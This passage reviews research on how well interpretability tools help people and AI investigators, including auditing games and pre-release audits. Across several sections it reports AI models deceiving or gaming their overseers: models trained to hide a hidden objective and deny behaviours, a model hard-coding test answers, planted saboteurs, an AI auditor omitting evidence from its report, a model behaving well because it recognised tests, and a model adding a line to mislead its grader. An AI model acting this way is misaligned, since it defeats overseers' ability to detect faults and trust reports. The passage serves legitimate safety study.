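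The look and popularity of the tools seem to have encouraged this trust. One participant in the first study said the charts were very transparent, which increased their trust. Another said, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right." But everyone saw charts, so neither study can measure how much trust the charts added. The scrambled charts lowered confidence in the model, so people paid some attention to the content. Some participants, though, used the charts to make up reasons for the model's predictions. One decided that the model was right to expect higher incomes for widowed people because they were likely to have inherited assets.

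People who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. These correlations were fairly weak (−0.27 between experience and confidence in the model), and the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the scrambled charts.

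Training in AI may also make some explanations too persuasive. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots made identical moves but came with different explanations. One explained its moves in plain sentences, and another only announced them ("I will move right"). The third displayed numerical estimates of how good each possible move was, without labels to show which number belonged to which move.

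Both groups generally ranked the robot that gave reasons highest, but the students' odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank were about twice those of the other group. The students also considered it more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves, even though they found it harder to understand. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, especially the students. The study measured impressions rather than decisions, and the students were not yet working engineers. Still, a list of feature scores such as "frequent change of address, 7.2" could impress an engineer in the same way.

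### Cues that nobody suspects

Kaur's questions directed people to the right input, but an engineer who receives a finished model may not know where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer whose model appears to detect arthritis from knee X-rays but actually relies on a hospital's tag in the image. They ask whether explanations would alert her to this.

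Researchers trained image models to depend on irrelevant cues. In one case, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, so the model learned to associate the tag with that age group. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and TCAV, which uses the model's internal activations. To use TCAV, an engineer collects images that contain a concept, such as a tag, and finds the direction in the activations that separates them from other images. The engineer then measures how sensitive the model's output is to that direction.

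If the engineer already suspected the tag or the stripes, saliency maps and TCAV could confirm that the model used them. Neither method could reliably confirm that it used the blur. If she tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and wrist, TCAV gave statistically indistinguishable results for a faulty model and a sound one. Saliency maps also often highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it.

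The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only one of the two groups received a warning about possible irrelevant cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | No warning, sound model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, sound model | Warning, faulty model |
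|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. That is slightly too harsh, since people who had saliency maps or TCAV but no warning gave the sound model a median score of 4 and the faulty one a 3. But these medians are crude. People who had a warning but no explanation even scored the faulty model higher than the sound one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful and argues that some explanations may reveal cues that nobody suspected.

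Engineers can also generate images that provoke a fault, which doesn't require having an example of it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in an image classifier. One made it label about 31% of photos containing a fork as cicadas. The researchers then used nine tools to generate or select images that pushed the classifier towards each wrong answer, hoping the images would resemble the trigger, such as the fork. For each tool, 100 contractors looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

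Even with the best tools, people chose correctly less than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No tool worked for faults triggered by an image's overall style. Images representing neurons inside the network helped less than images representing its final output.

Because the contractors weren't specialists, this experiment tested how easy the images were to interpret. A later contest gives a better idea of how well experts do. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that five entrants tried to identify four secret triggers, all everyday objects, by any method they liked. Two entrants found all four, two found three, and one found one. The entrants had a big advantage over Adebayo's engineer, because they knew that the faults existed and which wrong answer each one produced.

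One of the two successful methods turned the names of many concepts into directions in the network's activations, then searched for concepts that influenced the faulty network but not a sound one. An expert could also type in a new suspicion and test it quickly. This makes the method much more useful than a fixed chart, but it needs the right concept to be on the list and a sound network for comparison.

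### What a feature label leaves out

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid some of these problems because the engineer doesn't have to think of a concept in advance. But the passages used to label a feature are ones that activate it, so they don't show where the feature fails to activate on text that fits the label.

Suppose the bank's engineer finds a feature whose 20 strongest examples all concern foreign applicants, and labels it "foreign nationality". She then runs 1,000 applications through the model, 200 of them from foreign nationals.

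| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign applicant | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Other applicant | 4 | 796 | 800 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

When the feature is active, its label is right in 80 of 84 cases, or 95%. But the feature is active in only 80 of the 200 relevant cases, a sensitivity of 40%. Someone who reads only the activating examples would miss this. The feature's inactivity is also weak evidence that an applicant is not foreign, since foreign applicants make up 120 of the 916 inactive cases, or 13%, compared with 20% of all applications.

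The same gap can spoil a more careful test. The engineer might remove the feature from the activations, rerun every application and find that 10 refusals of foreign applicants become approvals. She could then report that nationality caused 10 refusals. But removing the feature changes nothing in applications where it was already inactive, so her test covered only 80 of the 200 foreign applicants. If nationality affected the other 120 at the same rate, the true number would be 25.

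In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for this problem in an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B language model. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 passages that activated it, asked for 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer.

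Most of these features did well, but the researchers had excluded 79% of the features they sampled, either because they were too rare or because they often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This may have favoured simpler features, so the true rate of the problem could be higher than 6%. Bad test passages don't seem to explain the failures. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

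One known cause is that training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time. If it has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, it can use fewer by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. The engineer's mathematics feature then doesn't activate on algebra. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more features, so a more detailed list of features may be less dependable.

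Rare features matter especially to an auditor, who is often looking for something unusual. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested features' sensitivity, meaning whether they stay active when a passage is reworded without changing its meaning. The study used autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features and discard the rest, mainly on GPT-2, a small and old language model. When that number rose from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while the autoencoders got better at rebuilding the original activations. A developer who judged the autoencoders only by how well they rebuilt activations would therefore have chosen the version with less reliable rare features.

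After rewording, 94.1% of the features just above the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. A tool could therefore mark borderline features as unreliable, which would help engineers more than a label alone. Huang and colleagues also changed the training method to make features more stable, which raised the sensitivity of rare ones by 8.8 percentage points.

### Features that do not drive the output

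A feature can have an accurate label and high sensitivity but little effect on what the model does. The same is true of information that a probe detects. Researchers often select features because their activity correlates with a behaviour, so they may choose features that have little effect on it.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by a correlation-based method barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. An engineer who relied on the ranking would have picked the wrong feature to explain the answer.

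The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, but they found the same problem across four combinations of models and autoencoders. They removed single features and checked whether the answer became more or less likely. Predictions based on correlations got the direction right in 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, got it right in 91% to 97%. The correlation method did worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss, possibly because it predicts no change for features that are inactive at the final word.

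An autoencoder can also pass a test as a whole without the test confirming any one feature's label. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) replaces a language model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and uses the result to set an upper limit on the original model's prediction error. The limits it obtains for three models are informative only in the sense that they are lower than the error from treating every possible next word as equally likely. The paper explicitly leaves aside whether individual features are interpretable.

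### Second tests and who suggests them

An engineer trained in machine learning can test her first interpretation of an explanation, but the test has to be independent of whatever is in doubt. Kaur's participant checked a suspicious pattern against the data that had produced it, and the bank's engineer relied on a feature that missed most foreign applicants. The engineer could instead write 200 pairs of applications that differ only in nationality and compare the model's recommendations. This would measure the effect of nationality even if no feature represented it well. If she found an effect, she could use the model's internals to investigate how it arose and try to remove it.

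Technical training doesn't tell an engineer which cue to suspect. A radiologist would know that a hospital tag is no evidence of a child's bone age. A loan officer might know that nurses on temporary contracts move often and usually repay their loans. Adebayo's participants rejected the faulty model only when they had a warning as well as TCAV, and radiologists and loan officers could supply such warnings. A bank therefore has good reason to let its loan officers report odd recommendations to the engineers, even if the officers never see a list of features.

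Kaur and colleagues recommend tools that users can question, which might help an engineer follow up a suspicion. In He's loan experiment, lay people who could question a language model about the AI's advice became worse at resisting the advice when it was wrong. A fluent answer could persuade an engineer just as easily, but she can also check the answer by running the model again.

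## Auditors searching for hidden behaviour in a model

The engineers who entered the image-classifier contest knew that the network had faults and which wrong answers the faults produced. An auditor usually has only a model that seems to behave well, and she has to find out whether it behaves differently in situations nobody has tried. If she finds nothing, she can't easily tell whether the model is sound or she has missed the problem.

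Researchers use auditing games to measure how often auditors miss problems. One group trains a model to behave badly in a particular way and to deny it. Other people, who don't know what the behaviour is, then investigate the model.

### A hidden objective and the teams that looked for it

The best-known auditing game comes from Marks and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the objective of getting high scores from its reward model and trained it to conceal this objective. A reward model scores answers during training as a stand-in for human raters. Reward models make mistakes, so a model that aims for high scores will do some things that people don't want.

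*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from this work, which is to train a model on invented documents that describe a behaviour. The paper includes a sample background for such documents, in which Oxford researchers discover that reward models across the industry favour behaviours that users dislike, and people share AI-written recipes that inappropriately include chocolate. Documents like these can teach a model a behaviour even if it never sees an example of it.

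Three of the four human teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it by inspecting the sparse autoencoder features active in the model. But autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and some of the others needed no access to the model's internals. Four teams are too few to estimate how much the features contributed on average, and the teams couldn't play again because they knew the answer.

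Anthropic therefore had AI investigators play the same game. Each was a language model that could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led the investigator to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often. The investigator then tested the target and found that this was true.

A single investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. This is lower than the chance that at least one of ten independent runs would succeed, which is about 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but someone would still have to recognise the right report among the ten.

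Anthropic found that interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to winning. This is the best evidence from the game that interpretability tools matter, but it has two weaknesses. Anthropic had developed the investigators on this same game, which may have inflated their results. The investigators also struggled with things people find easy, such as keeping track of a long investigation, so a tool that helped them might help a human auditor less.

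### Fifty-six models that deny what they do

One game can show that a tool sometimes works, but not how often. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to measure this across 56 models. The researchers made each one by training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model, to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some affect most conversations, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or adding vulnerabilities when writing code for AI training.

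The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. For one set of models, they wrote 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour and mixed in 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other set, they wrote 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour.

Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents on about 51%. To prevent this, the researchers collected prompts that produced confessions and rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. They trained half of the models only to imitate answers without confessions. The other half had tougher training that also penalised the original confessions, and in the first version of the benchmark they confessed on only about 1% to 2% of prompts. There are 56 models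 in total, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In every configuration it could chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 it also had one extra tool. It investigated every model 16 times with each configuration. At the end of a run it listed ten guesses, and another model checked whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. This standard is generous because wrong guesses carried no penalty, whereas a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was true.

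In the version published in March 2026, the investigator succeeded in about 37% of runs with chat alone. The researchers then found an error in the training data that made some models write the user's next message after their own answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, and the success rate with chat alone is now 35.5%.

| Tools in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
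|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forced openings, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only prompt the model, in unusual ways. Text completion drops the chat format and gives the model raw text to continue. Another tool has the model write what a user might say, which can bring out things it learned to hide when answering as an assistant. A forced opening makes the model start its answer with words the investigator has chosen. In the successful versions, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

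Text completion did so well partly because of how the researchers had planted the behaviours. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because those models had learned to write documents about PRISM-4's behaviour. Its advantage largely disappeared on models trained on conversations and then given the tougher training against confession. No tool raised success on those models by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered it.

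Five of the tools used the model's internals. Two changed the model's answers by adding a direction to its activations, and the other three were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. The easiest models had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, internal tools changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. After the tougher training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Activation oracles were among the best internal tools, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

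### From a feature to a confirmed finding

Despite these averages, an internal tool made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. One version of this model had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. In that version, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder.

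The autoencoder tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 most active features for each word or word fragment. The list was far too long to read, so another language model removed features about grammar and positions where the features had no common theme. Among the remaining features, the investigator saw some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments. It guessed that the model had unusual opinions about AI policy and questioned the model about them. After further questions, the model showed a bias against regulation that was specific to AI.

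The investigator used the features only to decide what to ask, and the model's answers provided the evidence. A misleading label would have wasted some questions but probably wouldn't have produced a false finding. Unreliable feature labels are therefore easier to tolerate in an audit than in an explanation for someone who can't test it.

The case is weaker evidence for giving auditors internal access. Activation oracles led to the answer in 14 of 16 runs, but two of the tools that only prompt the model did so in 15. Both the internal tools and better prompting found what ordinary conversation missed.

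Another model gave nothing but praise to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and no internal tool helped. Making the model write user messages worked better, because some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated employees of different AI companies. It found the bias this way in 15 of 16 runs, and in 14 of 16 for the version trained on conversations.

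### Good evidence that did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They gave a tool's output to a language model that had been told about the planted behaviour and asked whether the output would help an auditor find that behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test made little difference to the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

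To see how the gap can arise, suppose a tool produces a good clue for 80 of 100 models. An investigator that uses the tool on only half of those 80 sees 40 clues, and if it interprets half of the clues correctly, it finds 20 behaviours. It would have found some of the 20 by chatting with the models anyway, and time spent on the tool may cause it to miss others.

The investigator neglected useful tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available without a helper model. On behaviours that text completion with a helper reliably revealed, text completion without one succeeded in only about 15% of runs. When the investigator could dictate how the model's reply began, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. The helper improved results largely by doing this work automatically.

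Other tools misled the investigator. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the investigator spent time looking into them. The automated test conversations came from Petri, an auditing program whose standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. Investigators that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, investigators found the model that defers to users even when they are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But they found the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60.

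Even with the right evidence, the investigator didn't always form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only produced the answers the tests expected. One of the autoencoder's features represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for cheating. In another case, summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

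These failures resemble some from the user studies. Many of Spillner's participants barely looked at explanations, and most of Kaur's data scientists missed faults visible in their charts. But the causes may well be different. Spillner's participants could save effort by skipping an explanation, while the AI investigator gained nothing by stopping early, because the researchers kept prompting it to continue until it had written 25,000 tokens. The tasks also differed, since a clinician or loan officer gets a specific recommendation and may trust it too much, while the investigator received none and had to search an enormous range of possible behaviours.

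The remedies for people and AI investigators may also differ. Sheshadri's AI investigator did much better when a helper ran the tool for it and returned more material, but more material did not help the people in He's loan experiment. A designer who wants to help people should therefore test a remedy on people, even if it has already worked on an AI investigator.

### What a model represents and what it uses

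Some tools fail because little of their output bears on the model's decision. *Pando*, which found that sparse autoencoders and circuit diagrams helped little, also examined why. The study used 720 small models trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model was given ten pieces of information and followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. An AI reader tried to infer the rule from ten decisions, sometimes with a tool's output as well.

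The researchers measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a piece of information was part of the rule. The share was about 56% for the best gradient method and 2% or less for the logit lens and the autoencoder methods. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which piece of information was being scored, whether or not the model used it.

In the loan example, a tool like this would report "address history" for every application, even if the model ignored it. The best gradient method, by contrast, improved the reader's ability to name the relevant information by 16.8 points on F1, a combined measure of correct and missed items. The reader's accuracy in predicting new decisions rose by only 4.7 points, because that task also required working out the exact thresholds.

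*Pando* then tested whether an AI coding agent could improve the AI reader. The agent tried 78 variants in about 25 hours, including many based on autoencoders and other internal readings. The best one predicted decisions only one or two points better than the existing gradient method, so presenting the current readings more cleverly seems unlikely to help much.

### Odd behaviour that nobody planted

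A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unplanned behaviours in models' answers to prompts, most of which came from real users. They ran each prompt 30 times, had Claude flag surprising answers, and then edited the prompt to find the cause.

In one case, Google's open model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function in a short program that generates random numbers. In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", and these names apparently caused the mistake, which appeared in only one of 30 answers after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

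The researchers then tested whether tools for reading the model's internals could help an AI reader predict the results of such edits. The reader saw the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table shows how often the reader gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen edit that did substantially change the behaviour than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

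| AI reader | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any reader, and two of the tools made Gemini perform significantly worse. Giving Claude more tool calls or more text from the tools didn't help either. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap between a tool's evidence and an investigator's success may narrow as AI systems improve. The readers here were far more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5, so greater capability alone may not be enough to narrow it. However, predicting an edit is a different task from searching for a behaviour.

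The tools changed between 8% and 16% of Claude's answers, and the changes helped about as often as they hurt. With the natural language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, because the explanations tended to lead Claude to conclude that an edit would have no effect.

Two examples show how this happened. In one, Gemma recommended a model that can't write text as the basis for a chatbot. The autoencoder's explanations contained nothing about the difference between models that can write and models that can't, and the reader correctly predicted that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does wouldn't change its advice. In the other, a user asked about the goals that video streamers set, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a streamer the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an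 unrelated tool. The explanations referred to famous streamers, so the reader decided that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but when an edit changed the behaviour, the explanations the reader consulted stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The reader had to infer the link from the two being mentioned close together, and it could usually have done so from the conversation without the explanations.

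This also suggests why the same tools do better on planted behaviours. If a model has a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. An accidental behaviour is usually caused by something in the conversation, so the cause doesn't stand out. The names "max" and "min" were in plain view, but it was hard to recognise that they mattered.

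Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors who have already noticed an odd behaviour need internal tools to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test, though defenders of the tools often recommend them for this. They took four cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes. The autoencoder's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data, and one of the Claude models guessed this cause first in nine of ten attempts.

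This objection doesn't apply when the auditor hasn't noticed anything odd. In the AI regulation case, the investigator learned from the features where to look in a model that seemed normal. Karvonen and colleagues accept that such uses are valuable.

Their test also left out much of what an auditor can do. The readers could not change the prompt or the activations, because doing so would have given them the answer. A real auditor would make the edit and run the model again. A typical investigation would cost $1 to $2 in total. She would turn to internal tools for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that if the tools fail on questions with known answers, that is a bad sign for questions whose answers are unknown. They may be right, but nobody yet knows how closely the two kinds of question resemble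 each other.

### How the planting changes the result

Another problem with planted behaviours is that the result depends on how they were planted. Szablewski and colleagues trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If interpretability tools measured only the quirk, they should have done about equally well across all seven methods.

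The researchers also trained fresh "student" models, which learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Using activation oracles, an AI investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the original models but only 16.3% on the students. It succeeded in about 11% of attempts when the researchers had worked the quirk into the data for one stage of a model's ordinary training, which is probably closer to how an accidental quirk would arise. The ranking of the other methods changed from quirk to quirk and from one base model to another.

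The best results generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of the original model the researchers had trained it from. Auditors of leading commercial models often don't have access to such an original. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of their main results. The models tested had only about a billion parameters, and none of the quirks was dangerous, so the results may not apply to a large model with a serious hidden behaviour.

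Planting a behaviour can also make the tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that narrow training often damages a model's other abilities. Eighty of the models from *Pando* had lost about 14% of the original model's score for chat quality, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained them with a gentler method. Where general ability recovered most, the logit lens also improved most at helping a reader work out the rule. Some of the failures in *Pando* may therefore reflect damaged models as well as weak tools.

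Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the weights of the trained model with those of the original, which keeps much of the planted behaviour while repairing some of the damage. They also planted more realistic faults in medical models, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. An AI investigator was again more successful with models that retained more of their original abilities.

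An auditor therefore can't take a success rate from AuditBench and apply it to a real model. A real model with a dangerous behaviour might be harder to audit because the behaviour arose gradually from varied training, but easier in some respects because training hadn't damaged the model. The comparisons between tools are somewhat more useful, but they too changed with how the behaviour was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues sensibly advise testing any tool on models trained in many different ways.

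### AI systems as readers of explanations

In most of these experiments, another AI system read the explanations of the model's internal mechanisms. Such readers hardly existed when researchers first debated who should see explanations. An AI investigator can read thousands of feature labels and repeat a test hundreds of times, so it might be able to use a list that is far too long for a loan officer. But Sheshadri and colleagues still had to filter their lists heavily, because the raw output was too long and noisy even for an AI.

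Barez and colleagues argue that a model would have difficulty hiding deception from a sufficiently capable AI investigator with many tools, but acknowledge that activation oracles and similar tools have not yet clearly helped such investigators.

AI readers may be more useful if they test explanations instead of only reading them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, which treats a feature's label as a hypothesis. It writes examples that should and shouldn't activate the feature, measures the results, revises the label and records each step. It can also change the feature's activity to see how the output changes. These tests could expose features that don't activate on relevant text, and the record would let a human auditor check how InterpAgent reached a label.

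Human auditors would then depend on the AI investigator's reports, which can leave out important evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), using three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. An AI auditor held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, without examining the models' internals, and its overall report identified only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but left that evidence out of the overall report. A human researcher who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours.

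## Release audits, live monitors and the staff who act on alerts

Unlike researchers who plant a flaw in a model for an auditing game, a developer checking a real model before release doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The model may also behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic faced this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tried to solve it by looking at the model's activations.

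### Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests

One of Anthropic's tests used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could do something unethical for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence against itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the report published with the model, records no unethical action in any of them. But in more than 80% of its responses, the model wrote that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use.

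The researchers first looked for what had changed during training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the finished one. On the 100 scenarios, the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" had risen most in activity. They measured this activity only on the scenario text, before the model had written anything, so the increase couldn't simply reflect the model's own remarks about tests.

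Such a list needs an expert reader, because a loan officer would not have been able to tell which lines mattered. The rest of the top ten included "machine-generated text" and "prompt injection attempts", but also "colons after JSON field names in schemas", "word fragments and partial tokens" and JavaScript code. An automated process wrote most of the labels, and the researchers wrote their own for the features that interested them.

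A second method compared the models' next-word predictions instead of their activations. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between the predictions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, the resulting model pointed out tests more frequently, and often earlier in its response. This suggested that some recognition of tests was present even when the ordinary model didn't mention them.

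None of this showed that recognising a test changed what the model did, so the researchers chose 14 directions in the activations to find out. Ten were autoencoder features, including "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between activations. For example, the researchers subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario" from the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario".

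They then pushed the model's activations against one direction at a time while it worked through the scenarios. In the earlier two-number example, where the direction was (3, 4), moving the activation (4, 2) two units against it gives (2.8, 0.4) and lowers the score from 4 to 2. The model still runs, but its activations contain less of whatever the direction represents.

| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions after the push |
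|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 scenarios, steering with each direction made the model mention tests less often, and steering with some made it misbehave. In one scenario, the model had been sharing a company's secrets with students, and a gap in record-keeping meant it could delete the files that proved this. Normally it refused to delete them. When the researchers steered it away from the direction for "testing", it finished its routine work and deleted them. Its normal response hadn't mentioned a test, so it may have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so.

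As a control, the researchers pushed the model along ten random autoencoder features with the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions. The 9% figure is the highest of 14 results, so it overstates the typical effect, but random disturbance is unlikely to explain it. The control is less convincing for the four subtracted directions, because the researchers didn't give them the same length as the random ones.

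Anthropic considers two other explanations. The push may have damaged the model's reasoning, since the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Or the directions may mix recognising a test with behaving ethically, although none of the sentences used for the subtractions mentions good or bad behaviour.

The features were also poor at predicting individual cases. In a sample of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, among those that didn't mention a test, the features distinguished misaligned responses from acceptable ones only slightly better than chance. The features would therefore make a bad alarm for a single conversation, even though suppressing them changed the model's average behaviour.

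The report concludes that the model's recognition of tests grew during training and accounts for part of its good behaviour, but that the model also improved in other ways. Even after the most effective intervention, it misbehaved less often on the 100 scenarios than Claude Sonnet 4 did without intervention (about 11%). Anthropic released the model, called for more realistic tests and recommended making audits of model internals a standard part of safety testing before release.

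This helped auditors because it revealed a weakness in their tests, which they could fix by writing better scenarios. A customer who read it could do nothing except trust the published safety results a little less.

### Sentences from activations in later audits

Anthropic's auditors have since used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences, on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. These sentences can mislead readers who don't know how to interpret them.

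In one test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculator tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations of its activations contained references to deception, so an untrained reader might have concluded that the model had planned to lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that these references appeared only when the model gave its answer, and concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A diagram of the features supported another part of their account, that the model had worked out 491 before the tool replied and had relied on its own answer.

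The Mythos Preview case looks worse. The model was told not to use macros, which are reusable pieces of code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the work, a purpose the model hadn't stated anywhere.

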